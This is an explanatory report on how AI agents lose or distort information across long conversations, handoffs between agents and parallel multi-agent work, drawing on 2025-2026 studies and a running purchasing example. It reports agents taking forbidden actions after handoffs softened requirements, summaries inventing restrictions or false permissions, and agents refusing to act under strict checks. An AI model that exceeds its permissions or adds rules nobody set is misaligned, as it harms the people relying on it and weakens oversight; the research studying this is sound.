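The models had mostly not lost the ability to do the tasks. Laban and Hayashi measured ability by a model's 90th-percentile score over the ten attempts at an instruction, and unreliability by the distance from there down to the 10th percentile:

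$$U=P_{90}-P_{10}$$

The models' ability fell by 16% when the instruction was split, but their unreliability more than doubled, to about 50 points. The same model with the same facts could succeed in one conversation and fail badly in the next. The models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with guesses, and then build on those guesses when the real information arrived. Two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. Their longer replies may have contained more assumptions.

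Repeating the user's information helped only partly. GPT-4o scored 59.1% on four of the split tasks, 65.3% when the user repeated every earlier piece at each turn, and 76.6% when the user restated everything at the end. It scored 90.9% when given the same pieces as a list in a new conversation. The final restatement contained the same facts as the list, so the 14-point difference probably came from what was already in the context, including the model's own wrong attempts. A program that collects the user's requirements and sends them in a new call may therefore do better than one that keeps the whole conversation.

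The cause is still disputed. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the model misjudges what the user wants but its underlying ability is intact. This explanation is consistent with the small fall in ability described above and suggests that better communication would recover much of the lost performance.

There is good reason to expect newer models to improve. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, May 2026) reported that even frontier models still had the problem, but showed that training can nearly remove it. The training used a model's own behaviour on whole instructions to teach it how to respond when the same instructions came in pieces. Small models of 3 to 14 billion parameters then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance.

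OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than earlier models to treat a new message as a new goal and forget the original request. It also asks questions when a missing detail could change the outcome. OpenAI's announcement includes no score for split instructions, so the size of the improvement is unclear. The 39% figure is for models from early 2025 and is probably too pessimistic for those of late 2026.

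### Accuracy and cost compared with memory systems

*AgentMemBench* (Cherif, 2026) compared several ways of managing memory on 491 questions from LoCoMo and two sets of shorter conversations. A compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, wrote all the answers. Recall here counts only the first five results, and F1 again measures word overlap with the expected answer.

| Memory | Recall, LoCoMo (%) | F1, LoCoMo | Recall, all three sets (%) | F1, all three sets |
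|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 16 turns | 0 | 4.5 | 46.8 | 13.7 |
| Embedding search | 57.3 | 11.2 | 79.2 | 15.6 |
| Graph of names and relations | 0.1 | 4.4 | 36.1 | 12.7 |
| Summaries plus recent turns | 0.5 | 4.6 | 55.6 | 13.7 |

A fifth method added web search to the recent turns, which can't recover something a user said only in conversation.

Cherif's first method, called "in-context", keeps only the 16 most recent turns of a conversation that has about 600, so it doesn't test long context. By Cherif's count, a LoCoMo turn averages 20 tokens, so a whole conversation is around 12,000 tokens and would fit easily into any current window. The experiment shows that recent turns are a poor substitute for search, but not whether search would beat the full history.

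Over the three sets, embedding search raised recall by 32 points compared with using the last 16 turns, but it raised the answers' F1 by only 2. Cherif attributes the gap partly to the weak answering model.

The token counts are also doubtful. Cherif reports that embedding search used 5,126 tokens per question, about 17 times as many as the 298 used by the last 16 turns. But five turns of a LoCoMo conversation should come to a few hundred tokens at most. The paper defines this measure in one place as the size of the store and in another as the size of what reaches the model, and the first definition fits the 5,126 figure better. Another system in the same test, modelled on MemGPT, had almost the same recall with 178 tokens.

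Two other comparisons from 2026 did include the full history. In AgingBench, giving gpt-6-luna the full history worked better than either self-managed notes or a search over raw text. In RaMem's LoCoMo test, the full history helped the older GPT-4o more than RaMem did on questions about single facts, but RaMem did better overall. Full history therefore seems to be a strong choice for simple questions when it fits in the context window and the model is good, so price is the next thing to check.

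Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) lists GPT-6.2 Astra's price as $8 per million input tokens. Cached input, which OpenAI has recently processed and stored for reuse, costs $0.40 per million, down from $1.00 for GPT-6 Astra. Willison's *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (2026) notes that this is good news for long agent sessions. But according to TrustList, caching text for 30 minutes costs $10 per million tokens, and input and cache prices double for requests over 272,000 tokens.

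Suppose an agent makes 50 calls to finish one task. These are the approximate costs of supplying its memory, leaving out new messages and output:

| What goes into each call | First call | Each later call | All 50 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 tokens of retrieved entries, not cached | $0.04 | $0.04 | $2 |
| Full history of 122,000 tokens, cached | $1.22 | $0.05 | $4 |
| Full history of 900,000 tokens, cached | $18.00 | $0.72 | $53 |
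| Full history of 900,000 tokens, not cached | $14.40 | $14.40 | $720 |

The second row matches the length of an AgingBench history. At that length, using the full history costs only about $2 more than retrieval for the whole task, a small price if it prevents even one serious mistake. Near the limit of the window, it costs more than 25 times as much.

The comparison is worse for agents that work in many short sessions. If an agent runs once a day, a 30-minute cache expires between runs, so the operator pays the higher price every time. A cache also works only while the beginning of the text stays the same. If a program deletes an outdated fact from early in the history, the operator has to pay to process everything after that point again.

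### What a stronger model still needs

Better models have not made memory less important so far. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports the model's results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games whose rules and goals the agent has to work out by playing. The model scored 62.7% with the standard testing program and 99.9% with one that OpenAI had adapted. The adapted program kept the model's hidden reasoning between calls. According to Willison, it also compacted longer conversations, and the run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000. Because the program changed more than one thing, the preserved reasoning may not account for the whole 37-point difference. Even so, one of the strongest models available did much worse when the testing program carried over less of its work.

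A stronger model may also get more out of the same memory. When Anthropic had its models play the card game Slay the Spire, access to saved files improved Claude Fable 5's performance three times as much as the older Claude Opus 4.8's. This was a single game, and Anthropic was testing its own models, but the result is consistent with the AgingBench finding that stronger models help most where they write the memory as well as read it.

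Priya's order shows the limits of longer context windows and stronger models. Suppose her purchasing agent runs on the best model available and has the full text of every conversation it is allowed to see. If those include Thursday's conversation with the finance director, the agent doesn't need a search to find the decision or a summary to preserve the condition attached to it. It would probably also notice that Thursday's decision replaces Monday's note, if both are dated.

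Longer context windows and stronger models only partly solve the problem of outdated facts. In the STALE benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro usually accepted questions that assumed an outdated fact, even though it had the whole history. Better training could reduce this error further, since all the evidence is in the text.

Even a stronger model with a longer context window can't use a fact that is missing from its context. If the finance director mentioned a spending limit to Priya in the corridor and nobody wrote it down, the agent can't apply it. If only the intake agent's records show that the contract is unsigned, the purchasing agent's million-token window doesn't help until a program copies those records into it. And if finance withdrew its approval an hour ago, even a perfect record of Thursday's conversation is out of date, so the agent has to check finance's live system immediately before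 it places the order.

A stronger model can still help in these cases by checking before it acts. It might look up the contract if it has access, or ask Priya if it doesn't, and a short delay is much better than a wrong order. But it needs some sign that a fact is missing, and there is none in a summary that left out the condition.

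## What is lost when one agent hands work to another?

In a sequential handoff, a second agent continues a job from what the first agent wrote, usually without the conversations and tool results behind it. Compaction within one agent causes a similar loss, but in a handoff a different agent reads the result. That agent may have a different role and no permission to open the first agent's records, so it has little choice but to treat the handoff as true.

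Suppose the finance director approves Halden on the condition that the data-protection contract is signed before the first order. The intake agent then writes to the purchasing agent: "Finance approved Halden. The data-protection contract is still out for signature, but that is a formality and can follow the first order." Unlike the bare summary "Finance approved Halden", this version mentions the contract, so it would pass a check on whether the summary covers the main topics. But it no longer presents the signature as a condition, so the purchasing agent places the order and adds that a signature is outstanding.

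### How a requirement becomes optional

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of change on invented office tasks, such as sending a vendor summary outside the company before a security review has approved it. One model call saw the whole case and identified the missing approval. A second wrote the handoff. A third chose an action from a fixed list after reading the handoff but not the underlying policy. The permissions and the list stayed the same throughout. The 1,296 runs included only cases in which the first call had identified the problem correctly, so any failure arose in the handoff or afterwards.

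The researchers steered the writer towards five kinds of change. The table shows one version of each.

| What happened in the handoff | Requirement weakened or lost (%) | Forbidden action chosen (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Compression: repeated shortening | 97.2 | 31.9 |
| Convergence: repeated assurances that the risk was low | 76.4 | 33.3 |
| Plan assimilation: the requirement became an adjustment to an existing plan | 65.3 | 29.2 |
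| Ownership deferral: the next agent was left to sort out the approval | 76.7 | 60.8 |
| Precedent substitution: a similar past case stood in for current approval | 38.3 | 24.2 |
| Control: the requirement passed on directly | 0 | 0 |

These rates describe what happens to a requirement under pressure, and ordinary handoffs may do better. The third call also had instructions to treat an explicit blocker as binding and a caveat as non-binding, so the design itself caused some of the forbidden actions. Results also varied widely by model. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro with reasoning on did so in 58% of its runs.

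Sun and colleagues then repaired 64 damaged handoffs by adding an explicit stop, the unmet prerequisite, the person who can lift the restriction, and a permitted alternative. Forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. In a related test, they restored one item at a time. The explicit stop alone eliminated forbidden actions, while the prerequisite alone left them at 73.4%, compared with 81.2% without any repair. The handoff to the purchasing agent therefore has to include the instruction not to order until Halden signs, as well as the fact that the contract is unsigned.

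Telling the third call to check for authorisation also reduced forbidden actions, from 85.2% to 1.6%, with the same damaged handoffs. But the record is still wrong, so another agent that reads it later without the extra instruction can make the same mistake.

### Facts outlast the restrictions on sharing them

An agent arranging a meeting may need to know that an employee is busy at three o'clock. It may also learn that the employee is seeing an immigration lawyer, along with a request not to mention it. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Without Rules*, wrote 36 scenarios of this kind to see what survives a handoff. A judging model gave each restriction a score *sᵢ* of 1 if the handoff preserved it, 0.75 if it paraphrased it, 0.35 if it weakened it and 0 if it left it out. For a set *M* of restrictions, survival is the average:

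$$\sigma_b=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}s_i$$

They scored the facts that the next agent needed in the same way.

| Model | Restrictions, ordinary handoffs | Restrictions, 25-word limit | Facts, 25-word limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.954 | 0.690 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 0.880 | 0.580 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.915 | 0.557 | 0.977 |

With the 25-word limit, the models left out 25% to 39% of the restrictions entirely, but none of the facts. The original conversations averaged only 29 words, so the models dropped restrictions even when they had little to cut. These results don't measure how much would be lost from real histories, which are far longer. On 493 cases from PrivacyLens, a benchmark by other researchers, the score for restrictions fell to 0.28 under compression.

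Wang and colleagues also tested how the wording of a restriction affected the next agent. They gave that agent the sensitive fact with one of five wordings and counted how many of 48 outputs revealed the fact.

| Wording | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 44 | 38 | 35 |
| "Use discretion" | 35 | 24 | 18 |
| A polite request not to disclose the fact | 6 | 5 | 2 |
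| A statement that the fact is confidential | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| An order not to disclose it | 2 | 2 | 1 |

A polite request worked nearly as well as an order because it specified what the agent should not do. Softened requirements often failed in the office tasks, where the models had been told not to treat caveats as binding. A vague warning such as "take care with Halden" would probably fail in both settings.

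The researchers tried three remedies. The first used instructions and templates meant to protect the restrictions, but 20% of GPT-5-mini's outputs and 15% of DeepSeek's still contained leaks. The second deleted forbidden phrases from the outputs, but two outside annotators agreed that 10 of 130 outputs still revealed the secret. The third attached a list of permitted audiences to each fact, and leaks fell to 0 in 48 for GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek and 4 in 48 for Qwen.

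This last result is a best case, because the researchers supplied the correct lists for the "allowed audiences" field. When 30% of the audience labels were wrong, GPT-5-mini leaked 11 times and DeepSeek 15 times. When the models filled in a structured form themselves, two of the three preserved fewer restrictions than they did in free text.

Restrictions can also erode over several handoffs. In a chain of three, where each agent recalled only part of the previous record, the survival score fell by a further 0.38 for GPT-5-mini and 0.28 for DeepSeek after the first handoff. Later agents sometimes lost the secret along with the restriction, so leaks did not rise steadily along the chain.

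### Permissions that nobody gave

A handoff can also introduce rules that never existed. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) studied summaries that an agent wrote at compaction for its next instance. Chu could check each summary against a separate record of what the agent was allowed to do.

These agents were under no pressure, and false rules were rare in their summaries. Qwen3-8B invented a restriction in 1.2% of its summaries and stated a false permission in 0.1%. For gpt-oss-20b, the rates were 2.4% and 1.3%. These are minimum figures, because the AI readers that confirmed the errors saw only summaries that a simpler program had flagged. Many of the false permissions involved an approval that somebody had given and then withdrawn.

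To test whether these sentences mattered, Chu restored each task to the moment of the handoff and reran the next instance with neutral filler in place of the false permission. Unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, and from 17 to 11 in a later set of 48. The sentences seem to have caused some of the violations, but the agents would have committed others anyway.

Invented restrictions were easier to prevent. When Chu replaced the sentence "Some actions need approval" in the original instructions with one explaining where approval requirements come from, invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries on new tasks. Requests for necessary approvals stayed about the same.

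### Taking over another model's work

Developers sometimes switch models mid-task, either to rescue a cheap model that is struggling or to save money once the hard part is done. Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026), in *The Handoff Tax*, measured what the second model gains from the first one's history. They tested two pairs of models on 500 software problems. One pair was Claude Haiku 4.5 and the stronger Opus 4.7, and the other was GPT-5.6 Luna and the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. They switched models at seven points and varied what the second model received, for a total of 58,000 runs. The second model always had the original task and the files the first had edited.

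The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The baselines differ between columns because each column covers only tasks that were still running at the switch.

| What the second model received | Haiku to Opus | Luna to Sol | Opus to Haiku | Sol to Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 69.2 | 67.5 | 65.6 | 81.0 |
| Summary by the first model | 71.8 | 68.8 | 66.8 | 79.8 |
| No history | 72.4 | 79.7 | 60.9 | 75.4 |
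| *Weaker model throughout* | 60.7 | 58.7 | 54.6 | 63.6 |
| *Stronger model throughout* | 79.2 | 83.7 | 75.8 | 85.8 |

Stronger models that took over from weaker ones did best when they saw none of the earlier history, while weaker models that took over from stronger ones did worst without it. This is probably because a weak model's record contains mistakes that the stronger model then follows, whereas a strong model's record guides the weaker one. The difference was large for the GPT pair but only about three points when Opus took over from Haiku, and each task was run only once per condition.

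Passing the full history upwards also cost more for the Claude models, at $1.61 per task compared with $0.72 for using Opus from the start. Discarding Haiku's work at the switch and starting again with Opus cost $0.90 and solved more problems. The GPT pair did not show this pattern. Sol costs about eight times as much per task as Luna, so the rescue, at $0.36, was still cheaper than using Sol throughout.

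Losing the history does less harm in software problems than in most settings, because the task description contains the requirements and the edited files show much of what the first model did. The history can matter more elsewhere. When GPT-5.6 Sol took over a web search from Luna with the full history, it recovered 96% of the difference in quality between them. Without the history, Priya's purchasing agent has even less to work from, because the signing condition exists only in the intake agent's conversation with finance.

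### Does passing everything overload the next agent?

An agent can pass on its whole history to avoid losing a condition, but developers divide work among agents partly to keep each context short, and a full history makes it long again. In the Haiku-to-Opus test, each of Opus's steps cost 2.2 times as much with the full history as with Haiku's summary.

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, found less reason to worry about handoffs. They interrupted a coding agent at 181 points and had another agent take over with the edited files alone, the full log, a free-form summary or structured notes. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. The first agent always ran on a Qwen model.

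| What the second agent received | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4 | 42.5 | 34.3 |
| Full log | 52.5 | 49.2 | 49.2 |
| Free-form summary | 51.4 | 44.2 | 43.6 |
| Structured notes | 50.8 | 43.6 | 44.8 |

The full log worked best with all three models, although it was only slightly better than the notes for Qwen. It lengthened the first prompt to about 87,000 characters, compared with 10,000 for the notes. But agents without it spent so many steps rediscovering what had happened that the full log still cut the total text they processed by at least half. With Gemma and Devstral, agents given the full log also processed less text than those given the notes.

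This seems to contradict the result for stronger models taking over from weaker ones, possibly because the models here were closer in ability, so the first agent's log was less likely to mislead the second. The logs were also short by current standards. At roughly four characters per token, 87,000 characters is about 22,000 tokens, so the experiment does not test a handoff that nearly fills the context window.

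For longer tasks, Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, propose a way to calculate when dividing the work pays. Their "handoff tax" is the reliability lost when one agent summarises its work for another, unlike the cost of switching models measured by Ganz and colleagues. Let *ε(c)* be the chance that a step fails when the context has length *c*, and define the step's loss as

$$g(c)=-\ln\bigl(1-\varepsilon(c)\bigr)$$

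If a task succeeds only when every step does, and steps fail independently, the losses add up. Let *G₁* be the total for one agent whose context keeps growing, *G₂* the total for several agents that each start with a short context, *n* the number of handoffs and *h* the loss at each. Dividing the work is better when

$$G_1-G_2>nh$$

Their example is an agent that checks a ledger one transaction at a time. The task description takes 1,000 tokens, each transaction adds 400 and each summary takes 300. They assume that *g(c)* = 0.002 + 0.000005*c* and *h* = 0.02, so a handoff ruins the task about 2% of the time. Under these assumptions, a single agent has a 57% chance of checking 20 transactions without error, while four agents checking five each have a 71% chance. The advantage disappears if each handoff ruins the task more than about 9% of the time.

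These values are only illustrative, but Anchan and Sen also measured the losses for one model on a real version of the task. They predicted that dividing it among five-step agents would start to give better results than leaving it undivided at about 10 steps. Dividing it was better at 20, 50 and 100 steps, but they ran nothing shorter, so they did not test the predicted threshold. A ledger balance is also easier to write down correctly than a conditional approval, so dividing Priya's task could be a mistake even where dividing the ledger task is not.

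### Typed fields, sources and checks

A developer can also summarise most of the history but pass on the requirements in separate fields. For Halden, the record might contain:

- Not allowed: placing an order with Halden
- Until: Halden signs the data-protection contract
- Who can change this: the finance director
- In the meantime: remind Halden and tell Priya
- Source: the finance director's exact words on Thursday, with a link to the message

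The first four fields are the ones that repaired the damaged office handoffs. The fifth links to the original, so the purchasing agent or a person can check it without keeping the whole conversation in context. Little direct evidence supports such links. Salle and colleagues found that pointing agents to a file of their full history did not improve their scores, but opening one cited message is much easier than searching a transcript. As a related precaution, KC and Budathoki told the second agent to treat any handoff as evidence and verify it against the files.

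Programs can also check a handoff when it is received, and then check the decision that follows. In *Signed but Not Safe*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which only the first agent read the user's request. In one version, that agent listed each requirement as an exact quotation from the request plus a rule that code could test. A program discarded any item whose quotation did not appear in the request and checked the list's format on receipt. It then tested the final decision against the rules, allowed one correction, and took no action if a violation remained.

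The table shows the results without an attacker, as percentages of runs.

| Model and handoff | Met all requirements | Broke a requirement | Refused or failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, free text | 37.5 | 62.5 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B, structured fields | 43.8 | 56.2 | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B, checked list | 47.9 | 14.6 | 37.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b, structured fields | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, checked list | 63.9 | 11.1 | 25.0 |
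| gemma-4-12b, structured fields | 91.7 | 8.3 | 0 |
| gemma-4-12b, checked list | 77.8 | 16.7 | 5.6 |

For Qwen3-8B, the weakest of the three, the checks prevented many bad decisions, mostly by stopping the agent from acting. When another model shortened the handoff, violations with free text rose from 62.5% to 75.0%, while violations with structured fields or the checked list did not change.

The other two models did better with simple structured fields. They sometimes wrote a requirement incorrectly, and the program then enforced the wrong rule. gpt-oss-20b produced no usable list for 22% of tasks. When Chen and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a correct list, it never broke a requirement, although it still refused to act in 40% of runs. The main weakness is therefore in how models turn a person's words into rules.

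Chen and colleagues recommend asking the user or an approver to confirm the extracted requirements before an agent does anything irreversible, though they did not test this. For Halden, the finance director could confirm the five lines on Thursday, while the conversation is fresh. The ordering tool could then look up the contract's status and block the order if Halden has not signed. In the office tasks, supplying the result of a permission lookup eliminated forbidden actions even though the handoffs were still damaged.

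## Why do agents working in parallel fail to combine what they know?

Agents working in parallel can each have correct records and reason sensibly, yet still reach the wrong decision together. This happens when only one agent has the fact that would have changed the decision, and that agent has no reason to think the others lack it.

Social psychologists call this situation a *hidden profile*. Each member of a group has part of the evidence, the evidence they all share points to the wrong option, and they can identify the right option only by pooling everything. Garold Stasser and William Titus studied it in human groups in 1985. People in these groups spend more time discussing what everyone knows than what only one of them knows, so they often miss the better choice.

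Suppose Priya asks three agents to choose between Halden and another printing firm, Corvey, and all five facts below matter equally.

| Fact | Intake agent | Purchasing agent | Calendar agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halden is cheaper | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Halden uses better paper | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Corvey has signed the data-protection contract | Yes | No | No |
| Corvey delivered its last order early | No | Yes | No |
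| Corvey can print before the trade fair | No | No | Yes |

All three agents know the same two reasons to choose Halden, and each knows a different reason to choose Corvey, so all three vote for Halden. Together they have three reasons to choose Corvey and two to choose Halden. If only the intake agent mentions its private fact, the other two agents each have two reasons for either choice. If no agent mentions its private fact, discussion makes the mistake look safer, because each agent hears the others repeat that Halden is cheaper.

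### Fifteen models on hidden profiles

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 tasks of this kind. In one, four agents choose an evacuation site. They all know that West City has stocked hotels across a bridge, that East Town has shelter and volunteers beyond a tunnel, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each also has one private fact:

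- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill. This task is harder than choosing a printer because the private facts look unimportant on their own, so an agent that knows only about the truck has little reason to mention it.

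The agents did not know that their information differed. Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts did so 80.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67.1% in groups and 98.1% alone. Models that reasoned better alone did not reliably do better in groups.

People have the same difficulty. On three of the tasks, human groups scored 38.5% after discussion, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts. GPT-4.1 scored 23.3% after discussion and 73.3% with all the facts, so it was better than people at using complete information but worse at pooling separate pieces of it.

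Li and colleagues changed the discussion on 18 tasks to find out whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to use them. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Form of discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Structured exchange | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| Each agent's first message includes everything it knows | 92.6 | 98.2 |

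The models could use the facts once they had them. Telling agents to share everything worked less well, raising GPT-4.1's score from 23.3% to 46.7% on the three tasks that people also tried. Accuracy fell to 13.3% when the researchers extended the discussion from 15 rounds to 20.

In the structured exchange, each agent gives one or two relevant facts and a reason why the leading option might be wrong. After two rounds, it summarises the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty, then votes. This method uses few resources and worked well. However, an agent with one private fact can easily mention it within two rounds, while an agent with thousands of records still has to work out which ones the others need.

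Asking an agent to disagree is a less reliable remedy. One dissenter in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

Larger groups generally did worse. Groups of three agents scored 51.4%, and groups of seven scored 2.3%. However, groups of six did better than groups of five, and each size above four was tested on only five newly written tasks, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the decline.

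GPT-4.1 generated 57 of the benchmark's tasks, and the researchers kept only those that it usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved with only some of them. The benchmark therefore measures what happens when shared evidence is misleading, not how often that occurs, so the 30.1% doesn't estimate how often teams of agents fail in ordinary work. The models also date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at asking each other questions.

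### What agents have to tell each other

Sharing everything is impractical when each agent has a long history. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) examine how much agents need to exchange. They distinguish three requirements: the message must contain enough information (*sufficiency*), the sender must choose the right evidence (*selection*), and the recipient must use it correctly (*utilization*).

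In a simple example, two agents check a delivery. One knows which of two connectors the customer ordered, and the other knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly estimates a 50% chance of a match, whichever connector it sees. They learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, but if they share the connector types, they can tell whether the delivery matches the order.

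Chu and Shen measure this loss with the logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred. It is 0 for a certain and correct prediction and about 0.69 for a 50% prediction. Let *R(Z)* be the lowest average score anyone could achieve from information *Z*, *U* all the agents' private evidence, and *P* their exact probability estimates. All of them also have the shared information. The loss from exchanging estimates instead of evidence is

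$$\Delta_P=R(P)-R(U)$$

For the connectors, the difference is 0.69 − 0 = 0.69, which is the whole value of the evidence. Estimates are sufficient only when this difference is zero.

That can happen. Suppose a machine is equally likely to be faulty or sound, and three agents each read a separate sensor that is right 70% of the time. If all three sensors indicate a fault, each agent reports 70%. Averaging still gives 70%, but three independent signals are stronger evidence than one. The correct method multiplies the odds:

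$$\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^3\approx12.7$$

These odds correspond to a probability of about 93%. If the agents had also seen the same inspection, the program would have to remove the extra copies of that evidence to avoid counting it three times. With this correction, two Qwen models recovered the exact probability for all 32 patterns of readings.

Combining probability estimates failed when pieces of evidence mattered only when taken together. In a test of whether products met customers' requirements, it gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while forwarding the underlying specifications gave 60. A vote conveys even less than a probability, so no way of counting the three votes for Halden would reveal the case for Corvey.

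In the selection task, one agent had an error code and another had a manual listing whether each code required service. If the agent with the manual does not know the code, it has to send the whole manual to be certain of including the right entry, which takes about 64 bits for 64 yes-or-no entries. If the agent with the code asks for the entry it needs, the question takes six bits and the answer takes one.

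With messages limited to 64 tokens, Qwen3.5-27B answered 74 of 100 cases when a program sent as many manual entries as would fit, and all 100 when the agent with the code asked first. When a program compressed the whole manual to fit the limit, the model answered all 50 sampled cases with either method. Asking therefore helps most when the sender has more information than it can pass on, as an agent with a long history normally does.

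The agent has to ask the question, though. Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, left it out in 32 of 50 exchanges and got only 35 answers right. The answer was correct in all 16 cases where both the question and the relevant entry arrived.

Limiting the number of facts in a message can also cause omissions. When agents discussed the product requirements in turn, Qwen3.5-27B got 7 of 60 cases wrong, and a necessary fact was missing each time. The instructions limited the first speaker to two facts, although it had three relevant ones and enough room to send them all.

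Chu and Shen sent Qwen3.5-27B a complete compressed manual with 1,024 entries. It answered 22 of 25 cases correctly, and all 25 when they allowed it eight times as much reasoning. Asking first also gave 25 correct answers and kept the messages much shorter, but the agents processed about eight times as many tokens overall. These were small open models on synthetic tasks, so the categories of failure are more likely to carry over to other systems than the failure rates.

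### Why a shared memory does not settle the matter

A shared store lets every agent read what the others have written without exchanging messages, but agents can still act on old copies, overwrite each other's work or fail to check the store.

Computer processors face a similar problem. Each core keeps copies of data in a nearby cache, and when one core changes a value, the hardware updates or invalidates the other copies. An agent's context has no such mechanism. *CoAgent* (2026) explains that an agent that has read a value keeps treating it as current after another agent changes the original. Reading the store again adds the new value, but the old one usually stays and contaminates the context, because programs add new text at the end so they can reuse cached computation for the earlier text.

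Overwriting can happen even when every agent calculates correctly. Suppose the purchasing agent and a travel agent both read that Priya's budget has £1,000 left. The purchasing agent spends £600 and records a balance of £400. The travel agent, still working from £1,000, spends £500 and replaces the £400 balance with £500. The store now shows £500, but Priya is £100 over budget.

In a small test reported in *S-Bus* (2026), four agents wrote at the same time to the same entry in a store that kept only the latest version. Work disappeared without warning in all 20 trials. The test shows that this kind of store does not protect against lost work when agents collide, but it does not measure how often they collide, because the test forced them to.

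A common remedy in databases is to reject an update if the entry has changed since the writer read it. The travel agent would then have to read the new balance and decide again. This check has to happen before the agent books anything, because the store can't cancel a flight when it rejects the new balance. Repeating an action after a failure carries a similar risk. *CoAgent* points out that some writes are harmless to repeat, but repeating a request to create an entry produces a second entry. Marking Halden as approved again changes nothing, while placing its order again buys a second set of brochures.

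*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* proposes fixed rules that people can replay, which would help them find out why one entry replaced another. But replaying the rules can't alert an agent that the value in its context is out of date.

Researchers have only recently begun to define these problems precisely. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (March 2026) distinguished when other agents can see a write from how an agent should reconcile conflicting entries. It reported that nobody had formally defined consistency for agents' shared memory. By June, Ding and colleagues could cite a machine-checked classification of the errors that arise when agents write at the same time.

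The hardest failure to fix may be that an agent never looks for what other agents know. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) describes this problem at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. Agents managing other agents wrongly assumed that they shared information, and the agents they managed did not pass messages back for the rest of the team by default. Yan attributes this to training that had never required it. The article gives no failure rates, and measurements of this problem are scarce.

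Search only partly solves the problem. In the evacuation task, the agent that knows about the fire would have to search for the supply truck's destination, but nothing it knows connects the truck with the tunnel. A program could instead send important new facts to every agent, but sharing more also spreads mistakes. Ding and colleagues cite evidence that planted falsehoods spread more easily through shared memory than through separate memories.

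### The argument over dividing work

Developers have been arguing about whether to use several agents since at least 2025. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) identified 14 kinds of failure from 150 records that experts examined, and was released with a larger set of more than 1,600 records. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) counts coordination failures in 53.3% of the larger set. The records come from early frameworks and benchmark tasks, so they are useful as history but not for estimating failure rates in current systems.

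In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) made Cognition's case against dividing work among agents, using the example of a Flappy Bird clone. One agent builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and another builds a bird that moves wrongly. Giving both agents the full history would reduce such misunderstandings, but they might still choose clashing styles because neither can see what the other is doing. Yan therefore recommended a single agent with one continuous context.

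The next day, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* argued for dividing work among agents. A lead agent using Claude Opus 4 sent research questions to agents using Claude Sonnet 4, and together they outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. For example, the team found the board members of all the information technology companies in the S&P 500, while the single agent, searching one step at a time, did not.

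Anthropic's multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many tokens as ordinary chats, while single agents used about 4 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Much of the multi-agent systems' advantage may have come from using more tokens, so it does not show that several agents beat one agent on the same token budget.

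Anthropic's agents also had coordination problems. When the lead agent gave short instructions to research a semiconductor shortage, one agent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis and two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic advised against dividing tasks that require shared context or have many dependencies, and said most coding has fewer truly parallel parts than research. The companies disagreed less than the titles suggest, because Cognition was writing mostly about coding and Anthropic about research.

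Their later positions are even closer. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) recommends starting with one agent. It says several agents consistently do better only when irrelevant material would fill the context, when parts of the task can run in parallel, or when specialised agents would choose tools better or focus more closely on the task. Multiple agents typically use 3 to 10 times as many tokens as one agent on an equivalent task. Anthropic also advises dividing work by the information it requires, so the agent that writes a feature should usually write its tests too.

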